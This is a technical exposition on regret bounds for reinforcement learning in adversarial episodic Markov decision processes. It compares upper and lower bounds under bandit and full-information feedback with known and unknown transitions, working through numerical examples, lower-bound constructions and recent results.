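Two terms make up the regret bound. The stability term measures how much the noise in the estimates disturbs the learner. It is η times the expected sum of qₜ(s,a) · ℓ̂ₜ(s,a)² over all pairs and episodes. As with Exp3, one factor of qₜ(s,a) cancels against the probability of visiting the pair, so every pair contributes at most 1 per episode and the term is at most ηSAT. The penalty term, D(q*‖q₁)/η, measures the distance from the starting point q₁ to the best policy's occupancy measure q*. Within each layer, the entropy of an occupancy measure is at most the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs. Summed over H layers, this is at most H ln(SA/H), a value it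 can reach only when the layers have equal size. Hence

Reg ≤ ηSAT + H ln(SA/H)/η,

and the best choice of η gives

Reg ≤ 2√(HSAT ln(SA/H)).

In the example, η is about 0.0002 and the bound is about 429,000, or 4.3% of the largest possible loss. The earlier bound of Neu, György and Szepesvári was of order H²√(AT ln A)/α, where α is the smallest probability with which any policy visits any state. With S/H states in each layer, α is at most H/S, and even at that value their bound is larger by a factor of about √(HS), or 32 in the example.

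The proof needs one correction. The estimate of the penalty term requires q₁ to be the occupancy measure with the largest entropy, but Zimin and Neu start from the policy that picks all actions with equal probability. The difference matters when a single wrong action takes the learner off the good path for the rest of the episode. The uniform policy then stays on that path for h steps with probability A^(−h), and the relative entropy from it to the best policy is about ½H² ln A, which can be much larger than H ln(SA/H). Starting from the largest-entropy occupancy measure fixes this without changing the rest of the argument.

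The factor √(ln(SA/H)) can also be removed. Audibert and colleagues removed the logarithm from their combinatorial problem by running mirror descent with a power function, as in INF, instead of the entropy. Their general regret bound doesn't depend on the shape of the convex set, so it applies to occupancy measures too. With the regularizer −2 Σ √q(s,a), the penalty term is at most 2√(HSA)/η. The stability term is at most η√(HSA) · T, since the square roots of SA numbers that add up to H sum to at most √(HSA). Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a regret bound of 2.83√(HSAT), which is 283,000 in the example. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so the minimax regret for known transitions and bandit feedback is of order √(HSAT).

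### Policy optimization and the extra factor H

O-REPS has to solve an optimization problem over the whole process after every episode, which is slow when there are many states. Policy optimization avoids this by updating the action probabilities in each state separately, as most practical reinforcement learning does. It rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma. For the learner's policy πₜ and any fixed policy π*,

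Vₜ(πₜ) − Vₜ(π*) = Σₛ q*(s) · Σₐ ( πₜ(a|s) − π*(a|s) ) · Qₜ(s,a).

Here q*(s) is the probability that π* visits s, and the Q-function Qₜ(s,a) is the expected loss from taking action a in state s and following πₜ for the rest of the episode. The inner sum is the regret of a bandit problem at s in which each action's loss is its Q-value, so the learner can run a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 in every state.

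The weights q*(s) come from the best policy, not the learner's, so a state that the learner rarely visits may have a large weight. The learner estimates the losses in such a state badly. To address this, Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) subtracted an exploration bonus from the estimated Q-values, roughly in inverse proportion to the probability of visiting a state. The bonus spreads backward through the layers, so it also rewards actions that lead toward rarely visited states. Their regret bound is of order √(H³SAT) up to logarithms, H times the lower bound.

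The factor H comes from the second difficulty. A Q-value sums the losses from the current step to the end of the episode, so it can be as large as H and its square as large as H². If the proof bounds the stability of each state's update separately, it counts a late loss again in the Q-values of every earlier state, and the total is of order ηH²SAT instead of ηSAT. The penalty is still about H ln A/η, and balancing the two gives √(H³SAT ln A).

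Li and colleagues still listed this gap as an important open problem in their 2026 paper. In October 2026 two of them narrowed it. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, replace the average over actions in the definition of the value with a soft minimum. Working backward from the last layer, the learner computes

Q̃(s,a) = ℓ̂(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · Ṽ(s′), with the sum over the states s′ of the next layer, and

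Ṽ(s) = −(1/η) · ln Σₐ π(a|s) · exp(−η · Q̃(s,a)),

and then multiplies each π(a|s) by exp(−η · Q̃(s,a)) and rescales. If two equally likely actions have estimated losses of 0 and 10 and η = 0.1, their average is 5 but the soft minimum is 3.8. The more the estimates differ, the further the value falls below the average, and this makes the state more attractive to policies in earlier layers. The exploration bonus thus arises without a separate term.

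Although each update is local, Li and Tsuchiya prove that all of them together solve one optimization problem over occupancy measures, as in O-REPS. The penalty in that problem is the relative entropy between old and new action probabilities in each state, weighted by the new policy's visits. They can therefore bound the stability once for the whole process. It is at most η/2 times the expected square of the total estimated loss along a path. The squares of the single losses contribute about SA per episode, the same as in O-REPS. The products of two losses on the same path contribute up to 2HS more. The stability term is then about ηST(A + 2H)/2, and with a penalty of H ln A/η the regret is of order

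√(HS(H + A)T),

up to logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T. The bound holds with high probability, not just on average.

This removes the factor H completely only if H is at most of order A. For longer episodes, the bound differs from √(HSAT) by a factor of √(1 + H/A).

| Steps H | Actions A | Bound of 2021 relative to √(HSAT) | Bound of October 2026 relative to √(HSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
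| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 5.1 |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The last row is typical of control problems, which often have few actions and many steps. For these problems, policy optimization still has a weaker guarantee than O-REPS, and the new bound is close to H√(ST), which hardly depends on the number of actions. This indicates that the bound is loose, since the minimax regret grows as √A.

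### Losses that are small or change slowly

The bounds so far are for worst-case losses. In the hard instance, every loss is close to a fair coin toss in every episode. The learner's problem is easier if the adversary leaves most losses at zero or changes them only slightly between episodes, and Li and colleagues use three quantities to measure how much easier.

- L* is the total expected loss of the best fixed policy over all T episodes. It lies between 0 and HT.
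- Q∞, the second-order quantity, measures how far the losses stray from a single fixed loss function ℓ*. For each episode and each layer, take the largest difference between ℓₜ and ℓ* over the pairs in that layer and square it. Q∞ is the sum of these squares for the best choice of ℓ*, and is at most HT/4.
- V₁, the path length, is the sum of |ℓₜ₊₁(s,a) − ℓₜ(s,a)| over all pairs and all consecutive episodes. It can be as large as SA(T − 1).

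For the red and blue losses of the two-layer process, with 60 red and 40 blue episodes, L* is the 44 computed earlier. The best ℓ* is six tenths of the way from the blue loss function to the red one, which gives Q∞ = 60 · 0.4² + 40 · 0.6² = 24. V₁ depends on the order of the episodes, while L* and Q∞ do not. Each change of color alters four losses by 1, which adds 4 to V₁. If all the red episodes come first, there is one change and V₁ = 4. If each blue episode falls between two red ones, there are 80 changes and V₁ = 320.

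Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps a prediction m(s,a) for every loss, starting at ½, and moves it a quarter of the way toward each loss it observes. It then applies importance weighting only to the error of the prediction. The loss estimate is m(s,a) for pairs off the path and

m(s,a) + ( ℓₜ(s,a) − m(s,a) ) / qₜ(s,a)

for pairs on it. If the predictions are good, the estimates have little noise and the stability term is small. Follow-the-regularized-leader with such predictions goes by the name "optimistic". The regularizer here is the log-barrier, a weighted sum of ln(1/q(s,a)), which keeps every visit probability well away from zero.

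The regret now depends on the total squared prediction error along the learner's path. Comparing the predictions with three simple alternatives brings in the three quantities. Predicting 0 every time would give a squared error no larger than the learner's own loss, which is L* plus its regret. Predicting the best fixed ℓ* would give an error of at most Q∞. And if losses move slowly, a prediction that tracks them has an error of order V₁. The regret is therefore at most of order

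√( SA · ln T · min{L*, Q∞, V₁} ) + HSA ln T,

and the learner needn't know in advance which of the three is smallest. Lee and co-authors had obtained the bound with L* in 2020, while the other two were new for MDPs. Since Q∞ never exceeds HT/4, the bound is also never worse than √(HSAT) by more than a logarithmic factor and the final term.

The lower bounds come from a truncation argument. The adversary plays the instance with one bandit per state for the first αT episodes, where α is a fraction of its choosing, and sets every loss to zero from then on. In the later episodes all policies have the same loss, so the learner can't make up for earlier regret. That regret is of order √(HSA · αT), by the lower bound for αT episodes. Meanwhile the three quantities are small, because only the first αT episodes contribute to them:

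L* ≤ αHT, Q∞ ≤ αHT, V₁ ≤ αSAT.

Replacing αHT in the regret by L* or Q∞ gives the lower bounds Ω(√(SAL*)) and Ω(√(SAQ∞)), which match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. Replacing αT by V₁/(SA) cancels S and A, giving Ω(√(HV₁)).

In the running example with α = 1%, the adversary is active for 10,000 episodes. L* is at most 100,000, and the regret is of order √(1,000 · 100,000) = 10,000. This is a tenth of the value for the full run, because the adversary is active in a hundredth of the episodes and the regret scales with the square root of that number.

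The path-length upper bound √(SAV₁) grows with the number of actions, unlike the lower bound √(HV₁), and is larger by a factor of √(SA/H), or 10 in the example. The truncated instance doesn't show which bound is tight. With V₁ = 10,000,000, the upper bound from path length alone would be of order 100,000, but the same algorithm also has a bound from L* of order 10,000, which matches the lower bound. The question remains open for sequences in which the losses are large and eventually move far from where they began, but in small steps, so that V₁ is much smaller than L* and Q∞.

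The truncated instance is poorly suited to this case because its fresh coin tosses change about half of the SA losses in every episode. For the upper bound to be tight over its whole range, an adversary would have to force regret of order √(HSAT) while changing the losses by only about H in total per episode. Nobody has found such an adversary or an algorithm that rules one out. The question is open even for a single state, where the best upper bounds for bandits contain a factor of √A and the lower bound is √V₁.

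## Known transitions and all losses shown: only the logarithm of the number of actions remains

A learner that knows the transitions and sees all losses no longer has to try an action to learn what the action costs. Going from ten actions to a thousand then roughly doubles the unavoidable regret, whereas under bandit feedback it multiplies it by ten or more. (The factor √A returns when the transitions are unknown.)

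### Why the bandit proof fails

The bandit proof works because the learner pulls some arm at most T/A times, which gives it only about 2ε²T/A of evidence about that arm's advantage ε. Under full information, the learner sees every arm's loss in every round, so it gets 2ε²T of evidence about each arm, A times as much.

With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bandit adversary could hide a gap of 0.079. If the learner sees all 10,000 losses of the good arm, the divergence rises from about 0.13 to 127, and the learner can usually identify that arm within about a thousand rounds.

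The gap ε would have to shrink to order 1/√T to be undetectable, and the regret εT would then be of order √T for any number of arms. This lower bound is correct but too low when there are many arms, because it ignores the growing chance that some worse arm looks best by luck.

### The luckiest of A actions

If every loss is a fair coin toss, independent across actions and rounds, then every learner has an expected total loss of T/2 over T rounds. But regret compares the learner with the action that turned out best, and among many actions, one will have lost much less than T/2 by chance.

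Count +1 for each loss of 0 and −1 for each loss of 1, and let Zᵢ be the sum of these signs for action i after T rounds. Zᵢ is a random walk, and the action's total loss is T/2 − Zᵢ/2. The learner's regret, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore

½ · E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_A) ].

Each walk has a standard deviation of √T and ends above x with a probability of roughly exp(−x²/(2T)). About A · exp(−x²/(2T)) of the A walks end above x, and this number falls to 1 at x = √(2T ln A), which is roughly where the highest walk ends. Half of that gives a regret of about

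√((T/2) ln A).

Orabona and Pal (2015) give a rigorous version in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*. They lower the threshold slightly, to about √T · √(2 ln A − 2 ln ln A), so that the exponential equals (ln A)/A. The expected number of walks above the threshold then grows as √(ln A), and the probability that none exceeds it tends to zero. If none does, they replace the maximum with a single walk, whose average is at least −√T even conditional on its ending at or below zero. Their bound holds for T ≥ 7 and A up to e^(T/3), and its leading constant is optimal. However, its lower-order terms are so large that the bound is positive only from about 27,000 actions upward.

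For fewer actions, it is better to use the expected maximum of A normal variables, which the walks approach as T grows. The table uses this expected maximum for T = 10,000.

| Actions | Expected maximum, in units of √T | Lower bound on regret | Upper bound for Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 162 | 186 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 243 | 263 |

With ten actions, the lower bound of 77 also holds for bandit feedback, and it is higher than the bound of 51 from the bandit proof for the same number of rounds.

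The last column is √((T/2) ln A). When Hedge sees the true losses, the stability term in the inequality used to bound Exp3's regret is at most ηT/2, which gives a bound of √(2T ln A). A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so using the variance instead of the square in the proof reduces this term to ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln A/T) then halves the bound. The upper and lower bounds agree even in their constant when A and T are large, which is rare in this subject.

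When there are few actions, the adversary can do better than tossing an independent coin for each one. With two actions, tossing a single coin to decide which of them has loss 1 makes their totals drift apart faster, and the regret rises from 0.28√T to 0.40√T. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, list values from which the exact constants for up to five actions follow, and the constant for five is 0.69. In these cases, the optimal adversary ranks the actions by their totals so far, splits them into two groups by rank, and tosses a coin to decide which group does better in the next round. With four actions, for example, ranks 1 and 3 form one group and ranks 2 and 4 form the other. For six or more actions, Calder and Drenska proved that no fixed split by rank is optimal, and the exact constants remain unknown.

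### One such problem in each layer

The simplest hard MDP has H layers with a single state each, so that S = H. Every action leads to the only state of the next layer, and the adversary tosses a fair coin for the loss of each of the A actions in each layer. The learner faces H separate problems of the kind just described, and the regrets add up to about H√((T/2) ln A). This proves the lower bound

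Ω(H√(T log A)).

Adding states does not make this instance harder. Suppose each layer has 11 states and the learner moves to a random one, as in the hard instance for bandit feedback. A policy visits each state in one episode out of 11 on average, so a lucky action there reduces the expected loss by only an eleventh as much. But each layer has 11 states, so the total reduction is unchanged. Fewer visits to each state would slow learning under bandit feedback, but here the learner sees all losses in every episode.

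For the upper bound, the learner can run O-REPS with the true losses in place of the importance-weighted estimates. The penalty term is still at most H ln(SA/H)/η. The stability term is η times the sum of q(s,a) · ℓ(s,a)² over all pairs and episodes. The entries of q sum to 1 in each layer, so this is at most ηHT, compared with ηSAT under bandit feedback. The best η gives the bound of Zimin and Neu for full information,

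Reg ≤ 2H√(T ln(SA/H)),

again provided that the algorithm starts from the occupancy measure with the largest entropy. Compared with their bandit bound, it is smaller by a factor of √(SA/H). The earlier full-information bound of Neu, György and Szepesvári was of order H²√(T ln A), so Zimin and Neu exchanged a factor of H for the square root of a logarithm that includes S.

The upper bound contains log(SA/H), where SA/H is the average number of state-action pairs in a layer, while the lower bound contains only log A, where A is the number of actions in one state. With S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10, the logarithms are 4.6 and 2.3, which changes the regret bound by a factor of √2. The difference grows without limit as states are added, so it matters whether the dependence on log S is necessary or comes from a weakness in the proof.

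Two earlier arguments do not settle this. Audibert and colleagues note that playing m expert problems in parallel, with d/m experts in each, forces regret of order m√(T log(d/m)). Substituting m = H and d = SA gives the same logarithm as in the O-REPS bound, but the argument assumes that the learner can pick any pair in each layer, regardless of its earlier choices. In an MDP, the learner can choose only among the A actions of its current state. Zimin and Neu also state a full-information lower bound of 0.03H√(T log(SA)) for their process of S/H chains, again without a proof. If chance decides which chain the learner enters, the regret is only of order H√(T log A), by the same reasoning as for the 11 states. The log S can appear only if the learner itself can choose among many states.

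### A tree with A^H leaves

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the learner such a choice in *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*. Their paper covers processes whose unknown transitions are a weighted mixture of known models, but this lower bound uses only one model, so the learner knows the transitions.

The process is a tree in which each state has A actions, each leading to a different state, so H actions lead to one of A^H leaves. In a first version, the learner gets a reward, between 0 and 1, only at the last step. Each leaf is then an expert, and since ln(A^H) = H ln A, the regret is about √((HT/2) ln A).

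This version can't be converted to the losses used here. Ji and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is at most 1/H, so 1 minus H times the reward is a loss between 0 and 1. This conversion multiplies regret by H. Without that assumption, a reward of 1 at a single step would become a loss of 1 − H, far outside the allowed range.

Ji and colleagues solve this by spreading the reward. The first H/2 actions earn nothing and select one of A^(H/2) branches. In the remaining H/2 steps, every action earns the same reward, which is at most 1/H and depends only on the branch and the episode. The total reward lies between 0 and ½, so the regret is

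½ · √((T/2) · (H/2) · ln A) = ¼√(HT ln A).

(The theorem gives the constant as 1/√2, but half the depth and half the range reduce it to ¼. The order is unaffected.) For losses between 0 and 1 per step, this becomes

¼H√(HT ln A).

The tree has about A^H states, so ln S is about H ln A, and the lower bound is roughly ¼H√(T ln S). The O-REPS bound for the same process is about 2H√(T ln S). The two differ by a factor of about 8, so the ln S in the upper bound cannot be removed when S is as large as A^H.

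The same idea works for smaller state spaces. All actions in the second half of an episode have the same effect, so a single chain of states can replace each branch. If the first k actions select one of A^k chains of length H − k, the regret is about

(H − k) · √((kT/2) ln A),

and the process has at most HA^k states. For k up to H/2, this again comes within a factor of about 8 of the O-REPS bound. With A = H = 10 and k = 2, there are 100 chains of eight states, or 811 states in all. Over a million episodes the coin tosses force a regret of about 10,000, compared with 7,700 for ten single-state layers.

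Beyond about A^H states, the regret stops growing. To see this, take the soft-minimum update from policy optimization and apply it to the true losses. Its penalty term is at most H ln A/η, however many states there are. The total loss along a path lies between 0 and H, so the stability term is at most ηH²T/8. Balancing the two gives an upper bound of H√((HT/2) ln A), which is less than three times the lower bound from the tree. For long runs, the minimax regret is therefore of order

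H√(T · min{log(SA/H), H log A}).

The scale of the losses matters here because an adversary that can concentrate them is stronger. Ji and colleagues use *horizon-free* in their title to mean that regret grows at most logarithmically with H when the total reward per episode is at most 1. If this limit on the total were the only constraint, the adversary could put the whole reward into one layer for T/H episodes, then into the next layer for T/H episodes, and so on. Regret would then be of order √(HT log A) even in the process with H single-state layers. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge* (2025) proves a general lower bound of this type. For any set of N choices built from d components, regret is at least of order √(T log N/log d), which Hedge matches up to a factor of √(log d). When each component's loss may be as large as 1, Hedge over whole choices can do much worse than mirror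 descent with the entropy. Audibert and colleagues constructed a set of choices for which Hedge has regret of at least 0.01d^(3/2)√T at every learning rate, while mirror descent has regret of order d√T.

### Ten actions and a thousand

The table compares the two kinds of feedback for known transitions with S = 100, H = 10 and T = 1,000,000.

| Feedback | Bound | A = 10 | A = 1,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
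| All losses | Lower, from coin tosses | 7,700 | 16,200 | 2.1 times |
| All losses | Upper, O-REPS | 42,900 | 60,700 | 1.4 times |
| Bandit | Lower, one bandit per state | 14,900 | 172,000 | 11.6 times |
| Bandit | Upper, mirror descent with square roots | 283,000 | 2,830,000 | 10 times |

The O-REPS bound grows more slowly than the lower bound because its logarithm also counts states, and is already ln 100 for ten actions.

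Under bandit feedback, the regret doubles when the number of actions A quadruples. With full information, doubling the regret requires raising A to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000, as long as log A is the dominant logarithm.

The difference is also large when measured in episodes. With all losses shown, the O-REPS bound guarantees an average regret per episode below 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible loss, after about 184,000 episodes for ten actions and 368,000 for a thousand. With bandit feedback, the upper bound in the last row guarantees this only after 8 million episodes for ten actions and 800 million for a thousand.

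## Unknown transitions: why the number of actions matters even when all losses are shown

A learner that sees every loss knows the immediate loss of each action, but not where the action leads. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can estimate them only by taking actions and observing the next state, and it can do this for only H of the SA state-action pairs in an episode. Even under full information, every algorithm therefore has regret of order at least H√(SAT) on some instance, whereas with known transitions the regret depends on A only through a logarithm.

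### A waiting state, a tree and two final states

In the hard instance of Domingues and colleagues, one choice in a large process is slightly better than the others. They write S for the number of states at each step. This section calls that number n and writes S = nH for the total number of states in the layered process. The n states consist of a waiting state, a tree of states, a good state and a bad state.

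- The learner starts in the waiting state. One action keeps it there, and any other action makes it leave. It must leave at step W at the latest.
- It then enters a tree with d levels. Each action leads with certainty to a different state of the next level, so the last level has L = A^(d−1) states, the leaves.
- From a leaf, every action leads to the good state or the bad state with probability ½ each. The learner stays there until the episode ends.
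- There is one exception. At one particular step, in one particular leaf, one particular action leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε.

For example, let H = 30, A = 2, d = 3 and W = 10. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states, so n = 10. The loss function, converted from rewards, is as follows.

| Steps | Where the learner can be | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Waiting state | 1 |
| 2–13 | Tree (in a leaf at steps 4–13) | 1 |
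| 5–13 | Good or bad state | 1 |
| 14–30 | Good state | 0 |
| 14–30 | Bad state | 1 |

A learner that leaves at step h is in a leaf at step h + 3 and in a final state at step h + 4. Even if it waits until step 10, it reaches a final state by step 14, when the good state's loss drops to zero. Its expected loss therefore depends only on whether it hits the exception, and leaving early or late makes no difference in itself.

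There are 10 times to leave, 4 leaves and 2 actions, which makes 80 combinations, and the learner tries exactly one of them per episode. The process is thus a bandit with 80 arms. In general, the number of arms is M = WLA. If W is a fixed fraction of H, this is of order HnA, or SA when S counts the states of all layers. (The published formula for the waiting state permits one more step of waiting than the proof counts. The limit given here is the one that the proof needs.)

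### One informative transition per episode

The proof follows the one for bandits, with transitions in place of losses. In the reference process, no combination is special. In process i, combination i is special, and Nᵢ is the number of episodes in which the learner tries it. Let G = H − W − d be the number of steps in which the good state has zero loss, which is 17 in the example. Every episode in which the learner tries another combination costs it εG on average, so its regret in process i is

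εG · (T − Eᵢ[Nᵢ]).

To bound Eᵢ[Nᵢ], the proof has to measure how well the learner can tell process i from the reference process. In a bandit, the divergence between the two is the expected number of pulls of arm i times the divergence of a single pull. In an MDP, the learner passes through many states, and the corresponding identity is

KL(P₀‖Pᵢ) = Σ E₀[N(s,a)] · KL( P₀(·|s,a) ‖ Pᵢ(·|s,a) ),

where the sum covers all state-action pairs and N(s,a) is the number of visits to a pair over the whole run. To see why, write the probability of everything the learner observes as a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The action probabilities depend only on the algorithm and on earlier observations, so they are the same in both processes and cancel in the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of what is left is a sum with one term for each transition, and each visit to (s,a) contributes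 the divergence of that pair on average. The identity also covers learners that revise their policy in the middle of an episode.

Here, nearly all terms are zero, because the two processes differ only in one action, in one leaf, at one step. The remaining term is E₀[Nᵢ] times the divergence between a fair coin and a coin with bias ε, which is at most 4ε² for ε ≤ ¼. Pinsker's inequality then gives

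Eᵢ[Nᵢ] ≤ E₀[Nᵢ] + εT · √(2E₀[Nᵢ]).

In the reference process, the M numbers E₀[Nᵢ] add up to T, because the learner tries one combination per episode. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their square roots add up to at most √(MT). Averaged over all M processes, Eᵢ[Nᵢ] is therefore at most T/M + εT√(2T/M), and the average regret is at least

εGT · (1 − 1/M − ε√(2T/M)).

The best choice of the gap is ε = (1 − 1/M)/(2√2) · √(M/T), which gives

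(1 − 1/M)² · G√(MT) / (4√2).

At least one of the M processes must force this much regret on the algorithm.

In the example with T = 10,000, the gap is ε = 0.031, so the special combination reaches the good state 53.1% of the time. A learner that spreads its attempts evenly tries each combination 125 times. To detect the gap, it would need about 1/ε² ≈ 1,000 attempts at each, or about 80,000 episodes in all. By the bound, it misses the special combination in at least 49% of the episodes on average. Each miss adds 17 · 0.031 = 0.53 to the regret, so the regret is at least 2,620.

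### Why one transition is worth a factor H

In a bandit with 80 arms and losses between 0 and 1, the same calculation would give a regret of 154. The rest comes from the factor G = 17. The immediate losses of two actions differ by at most 1, but a transition determines where the learner spends the rest of the episode, and here a single favorable transition lowers the loss for 17 steps.

This also explains why the bound is √H times as large as √(HSAT), the bound for known transitions and bandit feedback. In the hard instance for known transitions, the learner faces S bandits and gets a useful observation at every step, HT in total, and a mistake affects only one step. In the tree instance, only the transition out of the leaf is informative, so the learner has T observations to divide among about SA arms, and each mistake affects a constant fraction of the H steps.

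The designer of the instance chooses how long the waiting period lasts. A longer period creates more arms but leaves fewer steps in which the learner can benefit from the good state. The table shows this tradeoff for the example with 10,000 episodes.

| Last step to leave, W | Arms, M | Payoff steps, G | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 26 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 2,340 |
| 10 | 80 | 17 | 2,620 |
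| 20 | 160 | 7 | 1,550 |

The product G√W is largest at W = (H − d)/3, which is 9 here. Domingues and colleagues use H/3, which is almost as good and simplifies the algebra.

### The theorem and its conditions

With W = H/3, and with d at most H/3, at least H/3 payoff steps remain. A full tree also has at least n/4 leaves, so M is at least HnA/12. Inserting these values gives the theorem of Domingues and colleagues. For every algorithm there is a process on which its regret is at least

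(1/(48√6)) · √(H³nAT), provided that T ≥ HnA.

Since S = nH, this is H√(SAT)/118 in the symbols used here, provided that T ≥ SA. (The published proof omits the square on the factor 1 − 1/M. The constant survives, because M is at least 8 under the theorem's assumptions and the squared factor is then at least 0.77, while the constant only needs ½.)

For the example, S = 300 and the theorem gives 625, about a quarter of the 2,620 from the direct calculation. Most of the difference comes from rounding down the number of leaves and payoff steps. The 300 states also include copies that the learner can never reach, such as the waiting state at step 20. Only 132 are reachable, and with S = 132 the regret is about H√(SAT)/19.

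The condition T ≥ SA keeps ε below ¼. If the run is so short that the learner can try each combination only once or twice, it can't reliably detect even a gap of ¼, and the designer can leave the gap at that value. After 100 episodes of the example, the regret is at least 250, or 2.5 per episode, compared with 0.26 per episode over 10,000 episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, state the lower bound for runs of any length. In the notation used here, it is of order

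min{ H√(SAT), HT }.

The two expressions are equal at T = SA, which is 600 episodes in the example.

The theorem assumes that n is exactly the right number for a full tree and that H ≥ 3d. The assumption about n is only a convenience. For other values of n, Domingues and colleagues build a balanced tree from some of the states and merge the rest into the good or bad state, which changes the bound's constant but not its order.

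The assumption about H is more serious, since the learner must get through the tree early enough to profit from the good state. A tree with n states has about log n / log A levels, so the condition fails once n exceeds roughly A^(H/3). For larger state spaces, Domingues and colleagues use only A^(H/3−2) of the states at each step, and the bound becomes a constant times

√(H³ · min{n, A^(H/3−2)} · AT)

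for n ≥ 11, A ≥ 4 and H ≥ 6. With A = 4 and H = 12, for example, it stops growing at 16 states per step.

This limit comes from the tree, and a different instance avoids it. Suppose that chance, not the learner, decides when it leaves the waiting state and which leaf it reaches, and that every pair of step and leaf has its own good action. The learner then faces WL separate bandits with A arms each. It visits each bandit about T/(WL) times, and a mistake still costs εG. Up to constants, the total regret is

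WL · G · √(A · T/(WL)) = G√(WLAT),

the same as with the tree, but L can now be any number, provided that the run is long enough. This is the instance with one bandit per state from the case of known transitions, except that the learner has to discover where the actions lead instead of what they cost.

### When all steps share the same transitions

With stage-independent transitions, the waiting state does not strengthen the lower bound. If an action in a leaf raises the chance of reaching the good state, it does so at every step, so attempts at different times all provide evidence about the same arm.

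For this case, Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting state and start the learner at the root of the tree. The example now has 4 · 2 = 8 arms instead of 80. The good state has zero loss from the moment the learner enters it, which leaves 27 payoff steps. The lower bound on regret over 10,000 episodes falls from 2,620 to about 1,030. In general, the bound is of order H√(nAT), or √(HSAT) with S = nH. The layered processes of adversarial MDPs generally have separate transitions in each layer, so the larger bound H√(SAT) applies to them.

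### From endless runs to episodes

The idea of hiding a better transition goes back to work on a single endless run. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure regret against the best long-run average reward. They describe a process by its diameter D. For each pair of states, take the expected travel time from one to the other under the policy that is fastest for that trip. The diameter is the largest of these times. After τ steps, every algorithm has regret of at least

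0.015 · √(DSAτ)

on some process, if S and A are at least 10, D ≥ 20 log S / log A, and τ ≥ DSA.

Their building block has two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Every action switches between them with a small probability δ = 4/D, except for one good action in the state with reward 0, which switches with probability δ + ε. They connect about S/2 copies of this block in a tree and put the good action in only one of them. For the proof, they let the learner jump instantly between the copies, which can only help it, and obtain a bandit with about SA/4 arms.

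The square root of D comes from two effects. A learner that finds the good action increases its share of time in the rich state by about ε/(4δ), so a given ε has a larger effect when the switching probability δ is small. But a small δ also makes the good action easier to detect, because telling δ from δ + ε takes about δ/ε² attempts, compared with about 1/ε² for probabilities near 1/2. Testing about SA arms uses all the available time when SA · δ/ε² = τ. The regret is then of order τε/δ = √(SAτ/δ), which is √(DSAτ) because D is of order 1/δ.

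In 2009, Bartlett and Tewari stated a stronger lower bound, in which a quantity similar to the diameter D appears in full instead of under the square root, but the claim turned out to lack a proof. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to complete the argument and obtained only the square root. They suspected that the argument counted the same regret twice. A bad decision can reduce future reward by as much as D, but the learner loses that reward over roughly the next D steps, and those steps must not add to the regret again. Jaksch and colleagues had already remarked that Bartlett and Tewari's quantity equals √D in their own example, so both bounds agree there. The tree instance avoids double counting because the learner makes only one relevant decision per episode, and the proof counts the full lost reward from that decision once.

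Replacing D with H and τ with HT in the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues gives H√(SAT), where S counts all layers, but this substitution doesn't prove the episodic bound. An episodic process is an endless process that returns to its start state every H steps. Upper bounds for endless processes therefore carry over to episodic ones, but a lower bound need not, because the hard instance used to prove it may not be episodic. The hard instance of Jaksch and colleagues isn't, because it lets the learner try the same action in the same state many times in a row, while in a layered process the learner visits each state at most once per episode.

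In 2018, Jin and colleagues adapted the instance by letting the learner play the two-state block for H steps and then restarting it. The block's switching probability δ has to be slightly above 1/H, so that the learner has time to settle into its long-run behavior within an episode. They then give each step a different good action. The learner gets only one observation per episode for each step, instead of H observations for a single shared action, which raises the regret by a factor of √H. They presented this as the intuition for the case of two states and two actions, and called the formal version "an easy exercise".

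Domingues and colleagues published the first detailed proof, as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021. The good and bad states in their proof are absorbing, meaning the learner never leaves them, so they didn't have to analyze how quickly a process settles. Later papers usually credit the bound to both groups.

### Fixed losses that everyone knows

All M processes share one fixed loss function, so observed losses add nothing to the divergence between the reference process and process i. The same proof therefore shows that the bound also holds under full information. If the learner also knew the transitions, it could compute the special combination before the first episode and have zero regret.

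The next table compares the two situations under full information. It uses a smaller version of the instance, in which the tree is a single leaf, with H = 30, W = 10 and T = 1,000,000. This version has 10A arms, 19 payoff steps and 76 reachable states. The upper bound for known transitions comes from O-REPS and holds for every loss sequence an oblivious adversary might choose.

| Transitions | Losses | Bound on regret | A = 10 | A = 1,000 | Increase |
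|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Fixed | Lower | 33,000 | 336,000 | 10.2 times |
| Known | Chosen by an adversary | Upper | 108,000 | 168,000 | 1.6 times |

With a thousand actions, the lower bound for unknown transitions is twice the upper bound for known transitions. A learner that doesn't know the transitions can therefore incur more regret against constant losses than a learner that knows them would incur against the worst adversary. With ten actions, the bounds don't determine which regret is larger.

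The need to act well while learning isn't the cause of the difficulty either. Domingues and colleagues also consider a learner that may experiment freely and only has to name a good policy at the end. Suppose it must come within α of the smallest possible expected loss per episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. For α ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16, they prove that on some process it needs at least

H²SA · ln(1/δ) / (3456α²)

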